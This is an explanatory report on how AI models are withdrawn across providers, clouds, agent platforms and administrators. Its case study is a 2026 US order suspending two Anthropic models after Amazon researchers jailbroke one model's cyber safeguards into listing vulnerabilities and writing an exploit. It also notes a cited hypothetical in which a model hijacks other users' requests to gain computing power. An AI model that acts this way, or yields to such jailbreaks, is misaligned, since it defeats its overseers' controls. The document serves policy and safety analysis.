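# Withdrawing AI models: how control passes from provider to platform to customer

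## How a model reaches its users, and who can withdraw it

An AI model such as Claude or GPT consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The company that develops the model, the provider, usually keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents and answers requests over the internet, so few users ever hold a copy. Users often reach the model through other companies. A cloud host, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, serves the model to its own customers. An agent platform, such as GitHub Copilot, runs models on tasks and lets its users choose which model to use. In a firm that pays for these services, an enterprise administrator decides which models the staff may use.

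Withdrawal means ending everyone's access to a model on one or more of these paths, either permanently or temporarily. A temporary withdrawal is also called a suspension. A restriction ends access only for some users, places or uses. Most withdrawals happen because providers routinely drop old models once newer ones exist. A few have other causes, as in June 2026, when the US government moved to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, traces that step to a warning from Amazon's chief executive and fears about cybersecurity and Chinese access.

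### One request, from the editor to the model and back

Suppose an employee writing software in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, asks Copilot's chat panel to explain the function that handles user logins. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Chat Explained* (2025) describes what happens next. The Copilot extension on the employee's computer searches a local index of the project, selects the relevant code and combines it with the question in one encrypted message. The employer may route that message through its own proxy, a server that inspects outgoing traffic. The message then reaches GitHub's proxy, which authenticates the user, enforces rate limits, runs its checks and forwards the request to the model. The answer streams back through GitHub's proxy, which may filter it again, and appears in the chat panel.

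According to Salva in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, GitHub's proxy tests each prompt for toxic language, relevance and attempts to trick the model, and it can cut short or discard an answer that fails its filters. When Salva wrote, all of Copilot's models ran in GitHub's own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. GitHub now names Amazon, Anthropic and Google as hosts of the Claude models in Copilot, so two requests for Claude from the same user may go to different companies' data centres.

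### What each layer can switch off

The provider can disable a model outright or close a single customer's account. It can do this alone on its own servers, but it may have to ask a cloud host to remove a model from the host's servers. In the June 2026 case, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said Anthropic had asked it to remove Claude Fable 5 for all users in all regions (Reuters, *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*). AWS (2026) had launched the model on both Bedrock and a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, so it had to revoke access on both.

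A cloud host can also decide for itself whether and when to remove a model. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, AWS removes a model from every region when it reaches its end-of-life date on Bedrock, and requests for it then fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. Bedrock's dates may differ from the provider's, so a model can be unavailable from one and still available from the other. For at least one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Bedrock instead follows the provider's terms, including the exceptions to the notice period for safety or compliance.

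An agent platform controls access to a model through the menu of models it offers and the proxy that forwards users' requests. If GitHub stops forwarding requests for a model, users lose access to it in Copilot, even if every cloud host still serves it.

The last party with control is the administrator. In Copilot, GitHub lets the owner of an enterprise account set most policies for everyone or leave the choice to the organisations inside it. The owner selects which models to allow from a list and can write rules that give a model only to named organisations, as GitHub's *Managing availability of default models* explains. If two organisations in one enterprise both license the same employee and their settings differ, the less restrictive setting usually applies, so the employee can keep access to something that one administrator has turned off. If the licences come from two different enterprises,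 the stricter setting almost always applies. People on individual plans have no administrator above them.

Bedrock's customers can similarly block models, but they must remember to do so. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* announced that models are now available by default, so a customer who wants to block one must write a rule denying access, either for a single account or across the whole organisation. AWS recommends blocking all models except those on an approved list. A list of banned models must be updated whenever someone releases a new model.

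### Every layer on a route, any route for a user

A route is one path from a model to a user, for example from provider to cloud host to agent platform to administrator to employee. A route is open only if every layer along it permits the model, so any one layer can block it. The user can still reach the model as long as at least one route available to them is open.

The employee in the example probably has more than one way to reach Claude. Copilot lets users supply their own key, a credential from a provider they pay directly, and the editor sends requests straight to that provider instead of through GitHub's servers. GitHub extended this feature to business customers in April 2026 and turned it on by default (*Bring your own language model key in VS Code now available*, 2026). If an administrator unticks Claude in the Copilot menu, employees can therefore still use it with their own keys,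 unless a separate policy disables personal keys in the editor.

Other gaps arise because GitHub's model settings apply to the signed-in account, whereas VS Code's device policies apply to the machine, according to VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. One device policy keeps all AI features off until the employee signs in with an account from an approved organisation, but it doesn't apply to an unmanaged laptop at home.

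Duplicate hosts have the same effect further up the supply chain. A platform that can get Claude from three clouds can keep running when one of them fails or withdraws the model.

### A worked example

Suppose people make 100 units of use of a model each day, over three hosted routes. All the figures here are invented.

- 40 units go through the provider's own app, where only the provider has a switch.
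- 35 units go through applications that companies have built on a cloud host. The provider, the host and each company's administrator have switches.
- 25 units go through an agent platform that gets the model from the same cloud host. The platform has a switch here in addition to the provider, the host and the administrators.

One company's staff account for 3 of the units on the two business routes. Suppose also that when people lose their route, half of their use moves to the provider's own app, if the app still works.

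| Layer that acts alone | Use left at once | Use left after people move |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud host | 40 | 70 |
| Agent platform | 75 | 87.5 |
| One company's administrator | 97 | 98.5 |

Only the provider can stop all use of the model, because every route to users goes through it. If the cloud host withdraws the model, it appears to stop 60% of use but ultimately stops 30%.

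All of this assumes closed weights, meaning that the provider keeps the file. If the provider publishes it, the model has open weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. If private machines add 20 units of use, the total is 120. When the provider, the host, the platform and every administrator all withdraw the model, the original 100 units stop but the 20 on private machines continue. If half of the 100 stopped units then move to downloaded copies, total use rises from 20 to 70.

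The provider can also shut off less of the model's use, because a cloud host no longer needs the provider's involvement to serve the model. GitHub offers Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on American Azure servers that GitHub and Microsoft manage, and sends no prompts to Moonshot. If the host in the example did the same, the provider alone could stop only the 40 units in its own app, leaving the other 80 of the 120 in use.

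An administrator's rules can also miss copies of a model, even inside a single cloud account. AWS has published instructions for blocking the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek, but it notes that the blocks do not apply to copies that customers import themselves or run directly on rented servers.

### Five measures for comparing withdrawals

Reach is the share of use that a withdrawal ends. When the danger comes from a few people, the share of their use that ends is what matters, and they may be the hardest to cut off. Speed is the time between the decision to withdraw a model and the closing of the last route to it. Precision is the extent to which a withdrawal ends dangerous use without ending harmless use. An administrator who blocks one team is precise, while a provider that shuts a model down worldwide has very wide reach and almost no precision.

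Reversibility is how easily whoever withdrew a model can restore access. It matters because some alarms are false, and a company that can easily undo a withdrawal can justify acting on weaker evidence. Substitution is what people use instead of the withdrawn model, and it can cancel out the other four.

A little algebra shows how. Let *u* be the use of the model before the withdrawal and *h* the expected harm from each unit of it. Let *r* be the reach, *s* the share of the stopped use that moves to a substitute, and *d* the expected harm from each unit of the substitute. Then:

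- harm before = *u* × *h*
- harm after = (1 − *r*) × *u* × *h* + *r* × *u* × *s* × *d*
- safety gained = *r* × *u* × (*h* − *s* × *d*)

Suppose a model has 100 units of use and causes 1 unit of harm per unit of use. After a perfect withdrawal (*r* = 1), 80% of the use moves to a substitute. If the substitute is a quarter as harmful per unit of use, total harm falls by 80 units. If it is equally harmful, total harm falls by 20 units, only because some users don't switch. If it is one and a half times as harmful, total harm rises by 20 units.

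Most users who lose a coding model want another one, and their substitute does little harm either way. Someone who wants help breaking into computers has more reason to keep looking and will choose whatever serves that purpose best. For such users, *s* is probably close to 1 and *d* is as high as the market allows, so the calculation needs to be done separately for them because an average over all users can mislead.

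Whoever chooses the fallback, the model that receives a request when the original model is blocked or gone, also determines *d*. Bedrock doesn't switch customers to another model automatically, so they choose the fallback themselves. Copilot lists the alternatives in the same menu as the original model. GitHub warns that one of them, Kimi K2.7 Code, may be less aligned than other Copilot models, with a higher risk of harmful output. That warning alone doesn't determine *d*, because a weaker model with looser safeguards may still do less damage than a stronger one.

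### Where the idea of revocable access comes from

The case for keeping a model where its maker can withdraw it grew out of a debate about publishing. Around 2021, people worried about dangerous AI research mostly debated "publication norms", meaning which papers, code and models to release. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that this debate was incomplete because a model is both information, in a file that people can copy, and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file.

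Shevlane called such arrangements structured access. They need controls on who may use the model and for what. They also need controls on modification and reproduction, because a user could otherwise retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an online interface to users it had approved.

Releasing only part of the information is a poor alternative. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with the chatbot until they found a replacement for that code online, which gave them full use of it.

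Shevlane argues that a developer who shares a model file cannot later take it back, and recipients can pass it on. This loss of control is serious because nobody can forecast well what a new technology will do. A developer who instead runs the model in the cloud can watch how people use it, change the rules and remove abilities that turn out to be unsafe. Shevlane considered ways of keeping some control over local copies, such as licence keys that expire and encrypted weights that need a secret key, but judged local control "an uphill struggle".

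An obvious objection to this arrangement is that it concentrates power in the companies that can withdraw a model. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that distributing copies gives people only the freedom to use a model, with no say over how others use it. His second point is stronger. Public oversight makes a company more accountable, but it also gives another body the power to withdraw the model, and outsiders may find a government's reasons for doing so no easier to check than a company's.

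In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) started from a company's ability to revoke access to its model and asked how the company should use it. They argued that tests before release don't catch everything, and that users can make a released model more capable by connecting it to tools or building agents around it. At a US Senate hearing earlier that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had discussed mechanisms for recalling dangerous models.

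Their toolkit runs from mild to drastic. A developer can block particular users, cap how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain applications or shut the model down. Shutdown has its own degrees, from taking the model off the market to destroying it. Around these tools O'Brien and colleagues built a four-stage process, borrowed from the way security teams handle computer break-ins:

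1. **Preparation.** The company works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger action and writes down who may decide. It agrees fallbacks with customers whose work is safety-critical, which might mean an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and puts its right to withdraw the model into contracts.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** It keeps testing the released model, watches inputs and outputs, collects reports from users and outside researchers, and sorts real incidents from false alarms.
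3. **Execution.** It alerts the authorities and other companies and judges how severe the incident is. Then it contains the damage, perhaps by cutting access to a short list of approved users, switches customers to their fallbacks and starts on the underlying fault.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** It tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring service. It also notifies customers, considers compensation and reviews why it missed the problem.

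O'Brien and colleagues pay particular attention to who has the authority to act. They point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line stop production. In one of their invented scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power one night while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team shuts it down under a written plan, without waiting for permission.

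Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but few products depended on either. Once thousands of applications rely on a model, shutting it down breaks them and sends customers to competitors, which could deter a company from withdrawing it. Badly set alarms are another obstacle, because overly sensitive ones lead to needless withdrawals or get ignored by staff, and those that aren't sensitive enough miss real problems.

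Competition is the harder problem, and it corresponds to the *s* × *d* term of the formula. A cautious company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less cautious one, and open-weight models may soon reach the same abilities anyway. O'Brien and colleagues proposed sharing information across the industry and suggested that developers could pool the losses from forced withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Neither measure changes what rivals can offer customers immediately after a withdrawal.

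The proposal also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to require any partner company holding a copy to follow the developer's decision, and they excluded open models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later included the same measures as one layer of "defence in depth", which combines several safeguards so that no single failure is fatal.

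An appendix to the 2023 proposal describes a way to withdraw some deployments of open models. Most large-scale use of AI runs in cloud companies' data centres, and those companies could help to detect a harmful deployment, identify the customer behind it and turn it off, whoever made the model. Investigators would first have to trace the harm to the right data centre, and the cloud companies could do nothing about a copy on someone's own hardware.

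## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software with AI. By Friday night Anthropic had withdrawn both from everyone, under protest, because of an order from the US Commerce Department.

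### From a phone call to a shutdown

The order came after Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells its models through Bedrock. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials about the researchers' finding on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies made similar calls around the same time. It isn't clear whether Amazon or the government made the first contact. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

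Amazon could have stopped serving Fable 5 on its own cloud, but only Anthropic could cut off all access to the model. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to do so. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. A source close to the company also told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and met no objection.

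Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm users had lost Fable 5. The shutdown took less than five hours, even though the three-day-old model already had a very large number of users. The argument over whether to shut it down had already taken most of the day. If Fable 5 was as dangerous as officials feared, anyone who wanted to misuse it had already had those three days to do so.

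### Why an order about foreigners removed the models for everyone

Lutnick's order did not restrict Americans' access to the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes from a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In US export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad, so the term included some of Anthropic's own staff.

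The order was formally a restriction on foreign users, but it became a withdrawal because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The order took effect at once, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can estimate where a request comes from, and Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, but it can't easily tell a German student in Boston from an American classmate. The problem is probably worse when people use the models through a business, since the provider may know only which company is paying. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the safe way to comply was to cut off access for everyone.

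Reddie (2026) remarks in passing in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since a worldwide outage draws more complaints than a nationality check. Still, when the government later let some users back, it named organisations and included their foreign employees, so nobody had to check each person's nationality.

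### What Amazon found, and whether Anthropic should have acted

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 with prompts that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker might use to break in. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mentioned only a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company described the exploit code in its longer account on 30 June.

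The administration's case came mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had got through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and Amodei refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks's post accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for lobbying to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, then keeping a consumer version online after someone had found a way around its safeguards.

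Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It unlocked one kind of behaviour, which the company compared to the code review that defenders do every day. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Officials had given only verbal evidence, although Anthropic had also read a report that it took to be the basis of the order. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak like this one justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no company could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them.

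Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

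Neither account describes Anthropic taking the model down when officials asked, but they differ on what the officials offered. Sacks said Anthropic could either fix the model or withdraw it, whereas Anthropic's source said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw it. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a newly trained filter, which it announced 18 days later, so its real choice that Friday afternoon was probably between taking the model down and leaving it up with a known vulnerability. A cautious company could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend to study the report, and if the pause had proved unnecessary, users would have lost a few days of service. But Anthropic had seen the technique and thought it harmless, and a company that takes its product down whenever an official calls without giving details is letting officials make the decision.

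One of two other explanations for the order comes from Semafor, which reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why officials used export law. But Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

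The other explanation is revenge. In February, after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. When the June order arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. In August, a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. The ruling makes revenge a more plausible explanation for the June order, but it concerned a different measure by a different department. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was part of a campaign against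 one company or a result of extreme hawkishness, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic tested eight models on the one exploit, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration as Fable 5.

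Kimi matters most here because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to a downloaded copy of Kimi, which no order would reach. If Kimi is as harmful as Fable 5, the formula for the safety gained by a withdrawal gives a result close to zero for determined attackers, at least for the tasks that Anthropic tested.

That qualification gives the administration's case some force. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter. A technique that gets easy flaws past the filter might also get through hard ones that no weaker model could find. Comparing models on the flaws Amazon reported can't rule this out. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison tests alone don't establish that. Lutnick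 gave no reasons in his letter, and Sacks described the danger only in general terms.

Anthropic's claim that the technique involved only routine defensive work partly conflicts with the list it published in July of what Fable 5's filters should block. The list allows some searching for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but it puts exploit development in a higher-risk category that the filters are meant to stop, and specifically names automatic exploit generation as something to block. By that standard, the one piece of exploit code was a failure of the safeguards, though a harmless one.

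Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The company says it stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't show how well it handles variants or new methods. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

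When the classifier blocks a request, the user is told and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8, an older model, was one of those that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless it has its own filters that refuse the request, a user who repeats Amazon's experiment may still get much the same list of flaws. If the worry was these particular flaws, the repair changed very little. It makes more sense as a precaution against someone using the technique to reach abilities Opus 4.8 lacks.

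Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300.

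CAISI's reported verdict is awkward for the government because a senior official has cited CAISI's evaluation as the basis for the order. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls. He told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong but the remaining risk too high, though the government has not explained such a judgement.

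### How the models came back

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported. They objected because defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

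The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

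So Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned before Fable 5. The government could check the short list of organisations that would use Mythos 5. They run and defend critical infrastructure and plainly needed the model, whereas Fable 5 would go to anyone with an account. OpenAI was working under a similar arrangement by then. It first released its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

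On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day, though it returned to some clouds and platforms sooner than others. Lutnick based his decision on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how to release current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

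Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated government partners will get early access to test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic also promised staff and computing power for joint research. It presented all this as an extension of nearly two years of voluntary cooperation, but it made the new promises while its two best models were switched off, so they are hard to call wholly voluntary. One person familiar with the matter had told Axios at the start that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now risk a quarrel with the White House.

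The order was easy to reverse, because reversing it took only a letter and Anthropic still had the weights. But the shutdown took less than five hours, while 18 days passed before Commerce lifted the controls. No rule required the government to review its decision by a set date.

### The legal instrument

American export controls work through licences. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. When BIS wants a new rule for a whole industry, it normally publishes a proposal and takes comments.

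An "is informed" letter avoids that delay. BIS writes privately to a single company to say that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, starting immediately. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Kessler told the House that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. Because the order was secret, members of Congress pieced together its legal form from public accounts and conversations with experts before writing to Commerce about it on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

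Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or a military-intelligence user.

The letter then required Anthropic to get a licence before sending the model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another or transferring it within one. Anthropic also needed a licence to release the model to a foreign person in the United States, which the regulations call a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India. Because of this rule, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign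 employees.

The military-intelligence provision is a poor fit for such a broad order. It concerns a specific group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality, Canadians included. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says there is no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

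### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even a valid control on the model would affect ordinary users only if using the model counts as exporting it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein observed that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

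Sending some of the model's answers to a foreigner might also count as an export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore count as controlled technology.

The third is access to the running model, regardless of what anyone asks it. Rozenshtein was doubtful about this one because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. He thought Commerce could justify a ban on all access only by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about. He still called the legal framework "facially plausible", in contrast to the Pentagon's earlier action.

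Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which was written with the text available, is more sceptical. Lutnick's order named the two models but did not identify particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. That weakens the theory based on answers, which would otherwise be the government's best way around the problem of access.

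The remaining claim is that letting someone use a model "releases" it to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release either, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets a reply and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS published three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. All three were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be largely pointless if BIS already had that power.

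Commerce has one serious reply, based on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then access does transfer some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same logic, the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't make each use of a model a release.

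Distilling a model may be more practical than reconstructing a large program, so the comparison is imperfect. But distillation requires many questions, so the risk of it could justify limits on volume or a ban on suspected copiers. It does little to justify requiring a licence for a single question from a tourist in New York. The sceptics have the better argument on access. The order is easier to justify for the few foreign employees who handle the weights directly.

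Other laws would not obviously have served Commerce better. Commerce could have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had abandoned. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, as in the measures against Russia, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

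One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The American company had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. It mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

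Legion dropped the suit after access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No court decided that question in Legion's case. Lifting the order had removed Legion's reason to sue, and Anthropic had chosen to comply and negotiate. The government therefore kept a power that is legally doubtful but worked within hours. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for new models.

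### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was over what counted as "serious", because the two sides had no common measure. Anthropic proposed one when it restored Fable 5, and in July it published a fuller draft written with its Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below it.

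An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, and the total gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, the capability score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The public descriptions of Amazon's finding are detailed enough for a rough test:

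| Axis | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output goes well beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison tests are right |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it exposed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | A user needs little skill or effort to get from the technique to a working attack | Uncertain; the prompting was simple, but the model produced only one exploit demonstration |
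| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Probably high, since defenders ask similar questions |

On Anthropic's evidence, the first row, capability, scores zero, so the finding is CJS-0. If the technique could have drawn out even a little of what only Mythos can do, the capability score would be above zero and the other rows would count. The technique's simplicity, which Anthropic and Moussouris offered as a sign that it was harmless, would then raise the score, because a simple technique is easy to find and repeat. Without ending the argument on 12 June, the scale would have narrowed it to whether the technique could draw out anything only Mythos can do. Testers could have tried to answer that question, and that focus might have helped a good deal in the afternoon's phone calls.

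Anthropic measures capability gain against whatever is available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since a withdrawal achieves little if the same help is available elsewhere. But the scale measures what a single jailbreak adds to the danger, so a low score doesn't mean the danger is low. Each time someone publishes a more capable open-weight model, jailbreaks of closed models score lower, although attackers as a whole have become more dangerous.

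Anthropic wrote the first draft of the test and ran the comparisons that give its own disputed case a score of zero. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and tests models for many developers, criticizes a wider pattern. He and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that laboratories listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of what they find and decide alone how quickly to fix it.

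In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Ben Hayum proposed giving the job to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a permanent process to collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry and assess the risk. Hayum's four axes are similar to Anthropic's, except that one is whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long conversations and autonomous work. The government would then choose a proportionate response, ranging from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access.

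Under that process, officials would have run something like Anthropic's comparison tests on models from several companies before sending the letter. Some grounds for suspicion would have remained, given how the same administration had treated Anthropic in the spring, but the company and the public would have had a test result they could dispute.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took up the idea and proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way of grading flaws in ordinary software. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily someone can deploy it. These criteria overlap with most of Anthropic's axes. A score from several companies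 would carry more weight than one from the company whose model is in question, but the Commerce Department wouldn't have to consult it before sending another letter.

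## How the Fable 5 suspension passed through clouds, coding platforms and customers

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time (21:21 UTC). By then people could use Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps, three large clouds, GitHub Copilot, GitLab and various smaller resellers, and all of these routes had to close. Status notices and one blogger's script recorded the times of much of what followed.

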